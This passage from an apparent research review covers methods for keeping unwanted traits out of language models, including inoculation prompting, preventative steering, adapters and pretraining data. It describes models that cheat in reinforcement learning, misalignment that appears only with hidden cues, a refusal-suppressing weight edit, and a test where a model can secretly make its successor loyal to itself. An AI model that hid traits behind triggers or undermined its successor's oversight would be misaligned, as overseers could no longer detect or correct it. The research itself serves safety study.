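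They also found that they could choose a prompt in advance by testing how strongly each candidate brings out the bad behaviour before training. This strength correlated with how well the prompt later protected the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The rule isn't fully reliable, though. In the sycophancy test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. The rule also failed on the Qwen base model, which didn't follow the instructions and so never cheated when asked.

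Inoculation prompting has also worked in large-scale reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that it cut the emergent misalignment caused by cheating in production training by 75–90%, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). However, the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, so a request to cheat can lead it to try cheating more.

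### Comparing the vector and the prompt

Grant and colleagues matched the two methods by how much each let the model learn a harmless habit, writing in capitals. They adjusted the strength of inoculation by changing the number of prompts from which they drew one at random for each training example. More prompts gave weaker protection. After training on the most malicious data, the "evil" score was 1.7 with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The matched settings were three prompts and ε = 2.

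At these settings, both methods reduced the trait by about the same amount. On "medium" data, which gave manipulative advice without open cruelty, the trait score was 34.3 with no defence, 1.3 with preventative steering and 2.0 with inoculation. On "heavy" data, the scores were 91.7, 33.3 and 31.6.

Preventative steering and inoculation differed greatly when the model was already malicious. Grant and colleagues trained a model on the heavy data, then trained it on the same data again. Compared with a second round without a defence, preventative steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation by 0.7. Raising the steering strength ε from 0.5 to 9 increased the reduction from 8.9 to 88.4 points. At each strength, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that steering prevented when training started from the original model. The simple model predicts this, since its final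 value doesn't depend on the starting point.

Inoculation works somewhat better with a single prompt, which is how developers normally use it, than with three. On a model trained on the medium data, single prompts lowered the score by an average of 4.8 points relative to further undefended training, compared with 0.4 for three prompts and 28.2 for preventative steering. After a shorter period of malicious training, single prompts lowered the score by 8.7 to 10.4 points, but on the heavily trained model they lowered it by at most 1.6. This is probably because a malicious model already assigns malicious answers a high probability, so the prompt can't make them much more likely.

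Vectors and prompts unrelated to malice gave little protection. The model kept 98% of its undefended score with a random vector of the same length, 97% with prompts made of random sentences and 95% with neutral instructions. A sycophancy vector was also ineffective, but sycophancy prompts gave scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0. Some of the protection depended on context. When the test used a different system prompt, the matched models' scores on heavy data fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 for inoculation.

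The results for other traits and models are less consistent. All scores are out of 100, and each method is applied at the strength chosen using the capitals test.

| Trait and model | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5-14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
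| Evil, Qwen3-4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

Inoculation looks much better on the last two models, but the two methods were only approximately matched on them. Llama wrote 97% of its text in capitals with preventative steering and 83% with inoculation, so steering was the milder intervention. But even at ε = 9, steering only lowered Llama's score to 23.1. A good single prompt seems to be at least as effective as a vector for preventing a new trait, and it is easier to use.

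Whether the prompt blocks only the trait it asks for depends on details of the training. When Grant and colleagues first tried to reproduce Tan and colleagues' result with Spanish and capitals, asking for Spanish blocked most of the capitals too, partly because they trained the model to predict every token, including those in the prompt. When they trained only on the answers, the share of capitals that survived rose from 35% to 92%, and with Tan and colleagues' full recipe it reached 98%. But even with that recipe, asking for capitals still blocked most of the Spanish.

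### Limits of the gradient explanation

Grant and colleagues tested whether the direction of the push causes the model to learn malice by changing that direction during training, with no vector or prompt present. When they forced the component along the "evil" direction to point away from malice, a model trained on malicious data scored 0.5 for malice instead of 90.0. When they forced it towards malice, a model trained on harmless data scored 97.7. The same changes along a random direction had no effect. Forcing the push towards malice also cut coherence from 89.4 to 31.0 in one test.

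The direction of the push can therefore control the trait, but it doesn't fully explain either defence. Deleting the component along the "evil" direction stopped training from pushing directly towards or away from malice, but the undefended model still scored 89.6, so it must have learned malice through other directions. Deleting the same component during preventative steering raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the undefended level, and deleting it during inoculation made no difference.

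After training, with the vector removed, the model trained with preventative steering had a smaller "evil" component in its activations than the original model, as the simple model predicts for a strong vector. But it scored 33.3 for malice, compared with 0 for the original model, so some of its malice must lie outside the direction the researchers measured.

A common account of both defences is that they "explain away" the trait, which makes the training answers easier to predict. This fits inoculation, which lowered the average prediction error on the malicious answers from 3.70 to 3.36. Preventative steering lowered the error only when weak, and raised it to 3.97 at ε = 2. The simple model also accounts for this, because its error is lowest where the push is zero, and beyond that point a stronger vector increases both the error and the push against the trait. In the experiment, the error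 was lowest at ε = 0.75, close to where the measured push changed sign.

The size of the change in the push doesn't predict how well a defence works. On Llama, inoculation changed the push about one seventh as much as preventative steering did but protected the model far better. On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination vector strongly reversed the push but barely protected the model. The measurement is more useful as a low-compute check before training. It correctly predicted that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would do little against malice. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered malice only from 91.7 to 81.4.

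### An audit of refusals

One argument for preventative steering was the finding that it preserves general ability. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether it also leaves refusals unchanged in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers with steering coefficients from 0 to 3, then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks.

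The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the share of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Hallucination score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

Attack success fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, while MMLU exam scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. Most of the fall occurred at coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 on every model. The vector therefore changed refusals much more than hallucination, and this change did not show up in the usual tests of ability.

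The side effect was beneficial here, and much of it may come from steering preventing damage from the training data. Without steering, models trained on hallucinated answers complied with far more harmful requests than models trained on sycophantic ones (61% against 8% on Llama). Perhaps training on invented answers teaches a model to answer everything, and the vector supplies some of that tendency during training, so the weights learn less of it. Tang and colleagues didn't test a random vector, so they can't rule out that any steering of this strength would have kept the models refusing harmful requests.

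For sycophancy, the changes were smaller, and two benchmarks, HarmBench and XSTest, gave conflicting results. On Llama, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench was 48% before and after, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%, a decline in safety that HarmBench alone would not have revealed. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

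Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors at run time, which brought both traits below 6 on every model. The two methods started from different models, so these much lower scores don't show that run-time subtraction works better than preventative steering. Run-time subtraction was tested on the original models, which had trait scores of only 4 to 34, whereas preventative steering had to counteract training that otherwise raised the scores to between 89 and 100. No coefficient could bring the two methods to the same trait score, so their side effects can't be compared at equal strength. Tang and colleagues also measured refusals only for preventative steering. A fairer test would subtract the vector at run time from the model trained on the bad data without steering.

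### Inoculation adapters

A prompt can inoculate a model only against a trait that it can bring out. Safety-trained models refuse to write hate speech on request, for example, and no prompt can call up an ability the model doesn't have yet. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a LoRA adapter. They first train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and train a second adapter on the mixed data, so the weights in use during this stage are

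W + ΔW_unwanted + ΔW_task.

After training, they discard the adapter that learned the unwanted trait and keep W + ΔW_task. This is the same subtraction used in weight arithmetic, but here the task adapter was trained alongside the discarded one, so there was less pressure on it to learn the trait.

In their clearest example, they trained a model on French answers written in a cipher that shifted each letter according to its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to use the cipher. With the inoculation adapter, it learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it had never seen an unencoded French word in training. The inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher, because the original model couldn't write in the cipher when asked.

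Riché and colleagues compared the methods in nine set-ups, each pairing a wanted trait with an unwanted one. The plain adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted ones than inoculation prompts or preventative steering did. To keep more of the wanted traits, the researchers added trainable gates, which reduce the frozen adapter's effect depending on the activation. The gated version kept about as much of the wanted traits as preventative steering did and suppressed the unwanted ones more. A third version, which also gates the task adapter, kept the most of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less.

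These rankings are tentative because the uncertainty ranges were wide and the results varied a lot between set-ups. The comparison also used a fixed coefficient of 5 for preventative steering, and Grant and colleagues' results show that this choice matters a lot. The evidence that the adapter must carry the right trait is stronger. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same result as no defence, and an adapter for an unrelated trait was clearly less effective than the right one.

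The adapters need an extra training run, but their data can come from an unrelated source. For instance, an adapter trained on general chat rewritten to be malicious protected a model learning from extreme-sports advice. The plain adapter also left fewer hidden triggers than inoculation prompts did.

### Moving a steered trait into the weights

Preventative steering keeps a trait out of the weights because the vector is present when training compares the model's predictions with the data. If the vector is present only while a model writes the data, the model trained on that data has to learn to produce the steered text without the vector, so its weights take on the trait.

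Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, use this to teach behaviours that a model rarely shows by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only when it appears among the sampled answers. Their method, vector-steered policy optimization, samples several answers to each question at different steering strengths β, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The reward for an answer is

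r = correctness + αβ,

where α sets how much the behaviour counts. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and it applies this update to the model without the vector.

Suppose α is 1 and the answers at −0.3, 0 and 0.3 are correct (worth 1 point), while the other two are wrong. In order of β, the rewards are 0.7, −0.15, 1.0, 0.15 and 1.3, which average 0.6. Training favours all three correct answers, and the one at 0.3 most. It discourages the wrong answer at 0.15 even though that answer shows some of the behaviour.

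In the main test, they trained Qwen3-4B to explain its answers either to experts or to beginners. A judge model scored how expert each explanation was, so a good beginner's explanation has a low score. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam:

| Method | Expert style: score | Expert style: accuracy | Beginner style: score | Beginner style: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
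| Original model | 26.3 | 44.0% | 26.3 | 44.0% |
| Extra reward for the style | 30.6 | 63.5% | 25.8 | 60.1% |
| Instruction while sampling, then removed | 30.5 | 59.2% | 26.1 | 52.9% |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3% | 21.4 | 64.9% |
| Steering while sampling, then removed | 64.3 | 75.4% | 12.4 | 73.7% |

The vector moved the style much further in both directions than the instruction did. This comparison is the most informative because the instruction, like the vector, shapes the sampled answers and is then removed.

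In a second test, closer to sycophancy, users included a misleading statement that pointed to a wrong answer, and the original model was right only 23.6% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the model little to learn from, because many groups of sampled answers contained no correct one. With steering towards independent reasoning, accuracy rose to 64.2%.

The reward is based on the steering strength rather than the behaviour itself, so training with a poor vector would reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues built their vectors from 200 pairs of answers that a stronger model had rewritten, and they name dependence on the vector as the main limitation. They didn't compare their method with run-time steering on style and accuracy, so it is unclear how much the training adds to ordinary steering.

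A model can also learn a steering vector unintentionally. In *subliminal learning*, a student model can pick up a teacher's preference, such as a love of cats, from number sequences that never mention it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes most of this effect to a single direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations but left the instruction to love cats in its prompt, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

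Students learned the teacher's direction even when it was random, but their behaviour changed only if the vector could steer the original model. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire a preference more strongly when its vector steered Qwen2.5-7B more effectively, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and the students didn't acquire those preferences.

Removing every mention of a trait from a steered model's output therefore doesn't make the output safe to train on, at least for copies of the same model. The effect mostly fails to transfer between unrelated models, whose directions differ. Students acquired the preferences with LoRA adapters but not with full fine-tuning, and only with optimizers that scale each weight's update separately, such as the widely used Adam. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training error without passing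 on the preference.

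## Whether a trait change survives later training

A model often goes through more training after a developer changes one of its traits. The developer may add new skills, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Glass and colleagues tested whether embedded steering survives further training. They edited the weights of five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then trained all the weights on ordinary data.

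### Embedded edits under further training

One edit suppressed refusals of harmful requests. The other shortened the answers that a model gives when the user asks for a brief summary. To measure how well the brevity edit lasted, Glass and colleagues used the preservation score described earlier, with average answer length in place of the refusal rate. Qwen3-14B's answers averaged 30.8 tokens at the start, 17.1 after the edit and 26.8 after further training on example answers:

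(30.8 − 26.8) / (30.8 − 17.1) = 4.0 / 13.7 = 0.29.

The edit therefore lost 71% of its effect, though that was only about 10 tokens because the model's answers were already short. The table shows the preservation scores for all five models. A score above 1 means the effect grew, and a score below 0 means the behaviour went back past its starting point.

| Model | Refusal edit, example answers | Refusal edit, reinforcement learning | Brevity edit, example answers | Brevity edit, reinforcement learning |
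|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect after training on example answers and 2% after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to how strongly the training data opposed each edit. They estimate that about 260 of the 262,144 example answers (0.1%) were refusals, while few examples directly opposed brevity. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the share of refusals. It also doesn't explain why Qwen and SOLAR lost most of their brevity. These two models lost the most of both edits, so the losses probably depend on the model too.

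The preservation score compares the edited model with the original before any further training, so it doesn't account for changes that further training can make even without an edit. After training on the example answers, unedited SOLAR refused 79% of harmful requests, up from 60%. The edited SOLAR ended at 62%, so the edit seems to have kept some of its effect even though its score is −0.04.

The same problem makes the brevity edit look more durable than it was. Reinforcement learning shortened the unedited models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9. The gap between edited and unedited models therefore shrank from 47.1 tokens to 36.5, or 77% of its original size, whereas the score implies 103%. Glass and colleagues report no comparison with unedited models for brevity after training on example answers, so the scores of 1.18 and 1.22 may only mean that the training data shortened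 answers in general.

These results aren't a fair comparison of supervised training with reinforcement learning, and the different data are only one reason. The supervised runs also had a learning rate ten times as high and took more than twice as many steps. In the refusal experiments, supervised training changed the weights along the edited direction about three times as much as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning may have preserved the edits because it changed the models less. It also had few refusals to reward, since the edited models almost never refused.

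### Behaviour can return while the edit stays in place

When refusals come back, one would expect to find that training had reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this with a recovery ratio. Let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream and d the direction that the edit targets. The row of numbers dᵀW describes how strongly each input to the matrix makes it write along d. The ratio compares the length of this row at three stages:

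ρ = (‖dᵀW_trained‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

A ratio of 0 means the row is as long as the edit left it, and 1 means it has regained its original length. The ratio averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs. It averaged 0.010 for the refusal edit after training on example answers, where the behaviour had recovered by 69%. No run reached 0.02, and the ratio did not correlate significantly with how much of the behaviour returned.

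Even a higher ratio wouldn't prove that training had reversed the edit. In the earlier example of folding a projection into the weights, dᵀW was (3, 2) before the edit and (0, 0) after it. Suppose further training changes it to (−0.2, 0.3). The row now has a tenth of its original length, so ρ is 0.1. But (−0.2, 0.3) is at right angles to (3, 2), so the matrix writes along d in response to a different pattern of inputs, and none of the old pattern has returned. In the real models, where the edit had removed the direction completely, the change from training similarly had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the original pattern. By a separate measure, which compares the training update with the whole edit, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and never more than 0.79%.

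The size of the weight change helps explain these small figures. In the refusal runs with example answers, the change that training made along d was about 2% as large as the original pattern, so it could have restored at most about 2% of that pattern, even if it had pointed in exactly the right direction. Yet this small change to the weights brought back most of the refusals, which is more informative than the small figures.

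A likely explanation is that the edit blocked one route between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but left the model able to do both. For example, a second direction might also carry some information about harmfulness, at a fifth of the strength that later layers need to trigger a refusal. Training could then restore refusals by making those layers five times as sensitive to the second direction, without changing the edited one. Glass and colleagues didn't trace the actual route. They expect that steering along the edited direction would no longer control the recovered refusals, but they didn't test this. They also measured only the output matrices of the attention parts and perceptrons, so they would have missed changes elsewhere.

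A developer therefore can't confirm that a trait change has survived by checking that the edit is still in the weights. Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where software allows it, because the developer can compute a new vector after each round of training. They didn't test models fine-tuned to show the same behaviours, so their results don't show whether embedded steering is less durable than ordinary training. OpenAI's beneficial-trait training limited how far the effects of later harmful fine-tuning spread, but it involved a different trait and a different kind of later training.

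### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A bad trait can also outlast the training meant to remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that behave well on ordinary questions but misbehave when a prompt contains cues resembling their harmful training data. Betley and colleagues had already seen a version of this in GPT-4o trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts evoked programming, up from 20%.

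Adding good data can hide a trait instead of removing it, as a simple calculation illustrates. Let u be the amount of the trait a model shows on every prompt, and c the extra amount it shows when a cue is present. Suppose all the bad examples contain the cue and call for an amount of 2. If the model trains only on these, any combination with u + c = 2 fits the data, including u = 1 and c = 1. Now add good examples that lack the cue and call for 0. The only combination that fits both kinds of example is u = 0 and c = 2. Ordinary tests, which lack the cue, will not detect the trait, although it is at full strength whenever the cue appears. A prompt that only partly resembles the bad examples might bring out some of it.

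Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset that closely fits this description, in which recipes for fish and seafood contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked it the usual eight questions for emergent misalignment, with and without a reference to the sea. None of the answers to the ordinary versions were misaligned. In the version where the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, and in the version where the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The fine-tuned model was also as accurate as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. GPT-4.1, however, gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

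The good and bad examples can also be quite different. In the next experiments, the bad examples were the insecure code and the good examples were helpful chat replies. The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with this prompt.

| Training | Model | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
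|---|---|---|---|
| Mix with 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mix with 90% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good replies | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |

Making 10% of the training examples good was enough to hide nearly all the misalignment from ordinary tests. But raising that share to 80% barely reduced how often GPT-4o was misaligned when the cue was present. Some misalignment with the cue remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix. For some questions, misalignment with the cue was most frequent at an intermediate share of insecure code, so a developer can't assume that less bad data always means less hidden misbehaviour.

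Training on the good replies afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the cue still produced about ten times as many misaligned answers as ordinary prompts did. But the rate with the cue was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and the substantial rates were confined to two of the eight questions. The original insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so the retrained model was trained on fewer than two good examples for every bad one. The model trained on the 20% mix had four good examples for every bad one, yet with the cue it gave misaligned answers about fifty times as often as the retrained model. The order of training seems to matter more here than the proportion of good data. Similar experiments with another set of good replies and with DeepSeek-V3.1 also left some conditional misalignment.

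The small residue may not be typical of larger training runs. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning at Anthropic. After later safety training on chat prompts, the models no longer showed misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where they worked as agents. The cue for the remaining misalignment was agentic work in general, which developers increasingly want models to do.

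### Cues left by inoculation

With inoculation prompting, every bad example contains the same request, which can become a cue for the bad behavior. The requests for teaching material in Betley and colleagues' control experiment can also become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues repeated that experiment with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but when they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either context. With GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers in the teaching context were misaligned. The requests for teaching material had therefore protected GPT-4.1 less than ordinary tests suggested.

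The cue can differ in meaning from the inoculation prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with a system prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, it also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt called it a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. These harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the effect came from combining insecure code with inoculation. This may be because any short description of the assistant's character resembles the training prompt in form.

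Another experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 answers shared an unusual format. Models trained on this data without inoculation said their name was Hitler 31% of the time when a test question asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of them when they were tested without a system prompt. When the test included the training prompt, nearly 100% of the answers named Hitler, far more than without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back, though the results varied widely between models.

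The effect on broad misalignment was much smaller. Models without inoculation gave misaligned answers 11% of the time, while inoculated models gave them 6% of the time without a system prompt and 13% with the training prompt. A different inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording therefore affects both how well inoculation suppresses a trait and which prompts can still bring it back.

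Two changes to the training reduced the problem. In the experiments above, the models learned from answers they had not written. To come closer to reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on them. With the same prompt at test time, 11.6% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on answers written by Qwen3-32B. Related but harmless prompts no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

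The other change was to include written reasoning in the training examples. After training on another model's direct answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time under the inoculation prompt. This fell to 3.1% when the examples included the other model's reasoning, which typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers that followed it, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on having the explanation in the training examples.

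Inoculation is still useful because most users will never write a prompt that resembles the training prompt, but a developer who relies on it has to test such prompts as well as ordinary ones. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test preventative steering. The steering vector could in principle also act as a cue, since it is present in every bad example, but a user can't supply a vector by typing.

### Traits set during pretraining

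Most of a model's training comes before fine-tuning, so a trait learned early has to last through a long series of later changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. Some models were trained on additional documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved well. Others were trained on documents in which the systems behaved badly. All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training.

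The test consisted of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one, the model designs its successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In both columns, the prompts told the model it was an AI.

| Extra documents | When the model read them | Before post-training | After post-training |
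|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AI behaving well | Throughout pretraining | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AI behaving well | Only at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| AI behaving badly | Throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| AI behaving badly | Only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Post-training removed more of the bad effect than of the good one. Training on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points before post-training and by 28.6 points after it. Training on documents about badly behaved AI at the end of pretraining raised the rate by 28.8 points before post-training, but by only 6.5 points after it. This makes sense, since training for helpfulness and safety would oppose a bad trait more than a good one.

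The model given documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one given no extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that already represents it well. They trained only one model for each condition, so the difference could also be chance. The documents described the same scenarios as the questions in the table, but the good effect also appeared on 1,503 questions about scenarios that none of the documents covered.

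Other effects of the documents lasted less well. Before post-training, the documents about good behaviour also lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on a personality test. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models' personality scores. The documents were about decisions by AI systems, not personality in general, so the behaviour they taught directly may have lasted better than its side effects. The documents about good behaviour also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on harmful data.

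In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) taught values more directly, by inserting short first-person comments based on a written constitution into about 10% of the training documents. Before post-training, a model with 3 billion weights that was trained on these comments throughout pretraining hardly differed from an ordinary one, choosing a risky action in moral dilemmas only 2.8 percentage points less often. After both had the same post-training, it did so 18.2 points less often, so a trait can be present in the weights before it shows in behaviour. The gap depended on post-training answers that expressed the same character, and it was only about 2 points in a smaller model.

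In another experiment that supports this, Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited that article, on average at 21% of the normal rate. The ordinary model never cited it because it had never seen it.

They then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This raised the share of direct harmful requests that succeeded from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early exposure to the constitution gave no clear protection. The models also did worse on tests of values, but those trained on the comments throughout pretraining still scored higher than the others. They also still scored higher when the researchers suppressed refusals in the weights, even though they refused less.

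When they added 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training to the chemistry data, an increase of 5%, harmful requests again succeeded only about 2% of the time, and the scores for values largely recovered. The safety examples were present throughout the chemistry training, so they prevented the loss rather than repairing it. The experiment doesn't show how many examples would restore the refusals after they were lost.

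These results cast some doubt on the idea that a behaviour fades mainly when training data oppose it, because chemistry lessons don't encourage a model to answer harmful requests. By contrast, Glass and colleagues' unedited models kept refusing after long training on data that contained about 0.1% refusals. The models and training settings were very different, but a behaviour may need a few examples in later training data to survive.

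### Gone, suppressed or hidden

A trait that no longer shows on ordinary questions may be gone from the model. It may also be suppressed, meaning the model can still produce it but something now holds it back, or it may show only in response to a particular cue. These three cases call for different tests.

| Test | Trait gone | Trait suppressed | Trait hidden behind a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
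| Questions with cues from the training data | Absent | Usually absent | Present |
| Ordinary questions after further harmless training | Absent | May return | Usually absent |
| Retraining on a few examples of the trait | Returns no faster than in a model that never had it | Returns faster | Probably returns faster |

To test whether post-training had only suppressed what their models learned in pretraining, Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on 1.86 million more harmless conversations, consisting of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. If it had, the misalignment rates might have drifted back towards their earlier values. They stayed roughly where post-training had left them. This is evidence against suppression, but only for one kind of further training, and the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions.

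The return of refusals in Glass and colleagues' experiment looks more like suppression, since about 260 refusals among the training examples were enough to restore much of the behaviour. Confirming this would require training a similar model that had never learned to refuse on the same examples, to see whether it learned more slowly. Adding a trait's direction to the activations can also reveal suppression. Nadaf's edited model became misaligned again when the direction was added at the same strength that made the unedited model misaligned.

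A trait can also seem to disappear because the test no longer works. After the chemistry training, Minder and colleagues' models became much less likely to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. One model's score on the constitution test fell from 66.7% to 40.1% under the usual scoring. When the researchers had the model complete a sentence naming the best option, it scored about 56%, so more than half of the apparent loss of values came from the change in how it answered.

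Cues are the hardest to test for because the tester has to guess them. A developer who still has the training data can write test prompts that copy the topic, format and system prompt of each dataset. The original model should get the same prompts, since a prompt that calls the assistant evil may produce bad answers from any model. An outside tester without the data can only try many kinds of task and hope to find the cue.

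Even with the right cue, a small test can miss a rare behaviour. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, as in the retrained GPT-4o, the chance that a sample of 100 contains none is 0.9959¹⁰⁰, or about 66%. A tester would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

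## Side effects on other behaviours and abilities

A trait change that works and lasts may also change other behaviours. Suppose a model's activations have one component for deferring to the user and another for agreeing with a statement. A developer derives a sycophancy vector by contrasting flattering answers with blunt ones. The flattering answers also contain "yes" more often, so the vector is (1, 0.8). Subtracting twice this vector lowers the deference component by 2 and the agreement component by 1.6. The software makes the same subtraction when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, even though there is no deference to remove. If the developer raises the coefficient from 2 to 20, both components may end up far outside their usual range, making the model's text incoherent.

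Side effects of steering therefore have three main causes: a direction that carries more than the trait, a push applied where nothing needs changing, and a coefficient that is too large. (The first also affects weight arithmetic, since the task vector for toxic text carried some general ability.)

A steering vector built for one trait can also change another. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, in which an act's rightness depends on the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, in which it depends on the welfare the act produces. Prompting a model to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, but either vector moved both scores in a similar way, because the two vectors mostly shared a direction for applying an ethical framework in general. Vectors for an optimistic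 and a pessimistic tone shared much less, so the problem depends on the trait.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social bias suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate scores did not show this difference.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ordinary activations stay within a limited region, and that later layers can't reliably process activations that large coefficients push outside it. Its formula for the resulting decline explained over 95% of the variation in most of its tests. But the version for trait strength has nine adjustable numbers, so a good fit is only weak evidence for the explanation. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that trait expression and coherence also fall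 as more vectors are combined.

Exam scores may not reveal the damage that steering does to a model. In *Steering at the Source*, Qwen2.5-7B became less coherent as persona steering grew stronger, but its MMLU scores barely changed.

### Steering against sycophancy and agreement with facts

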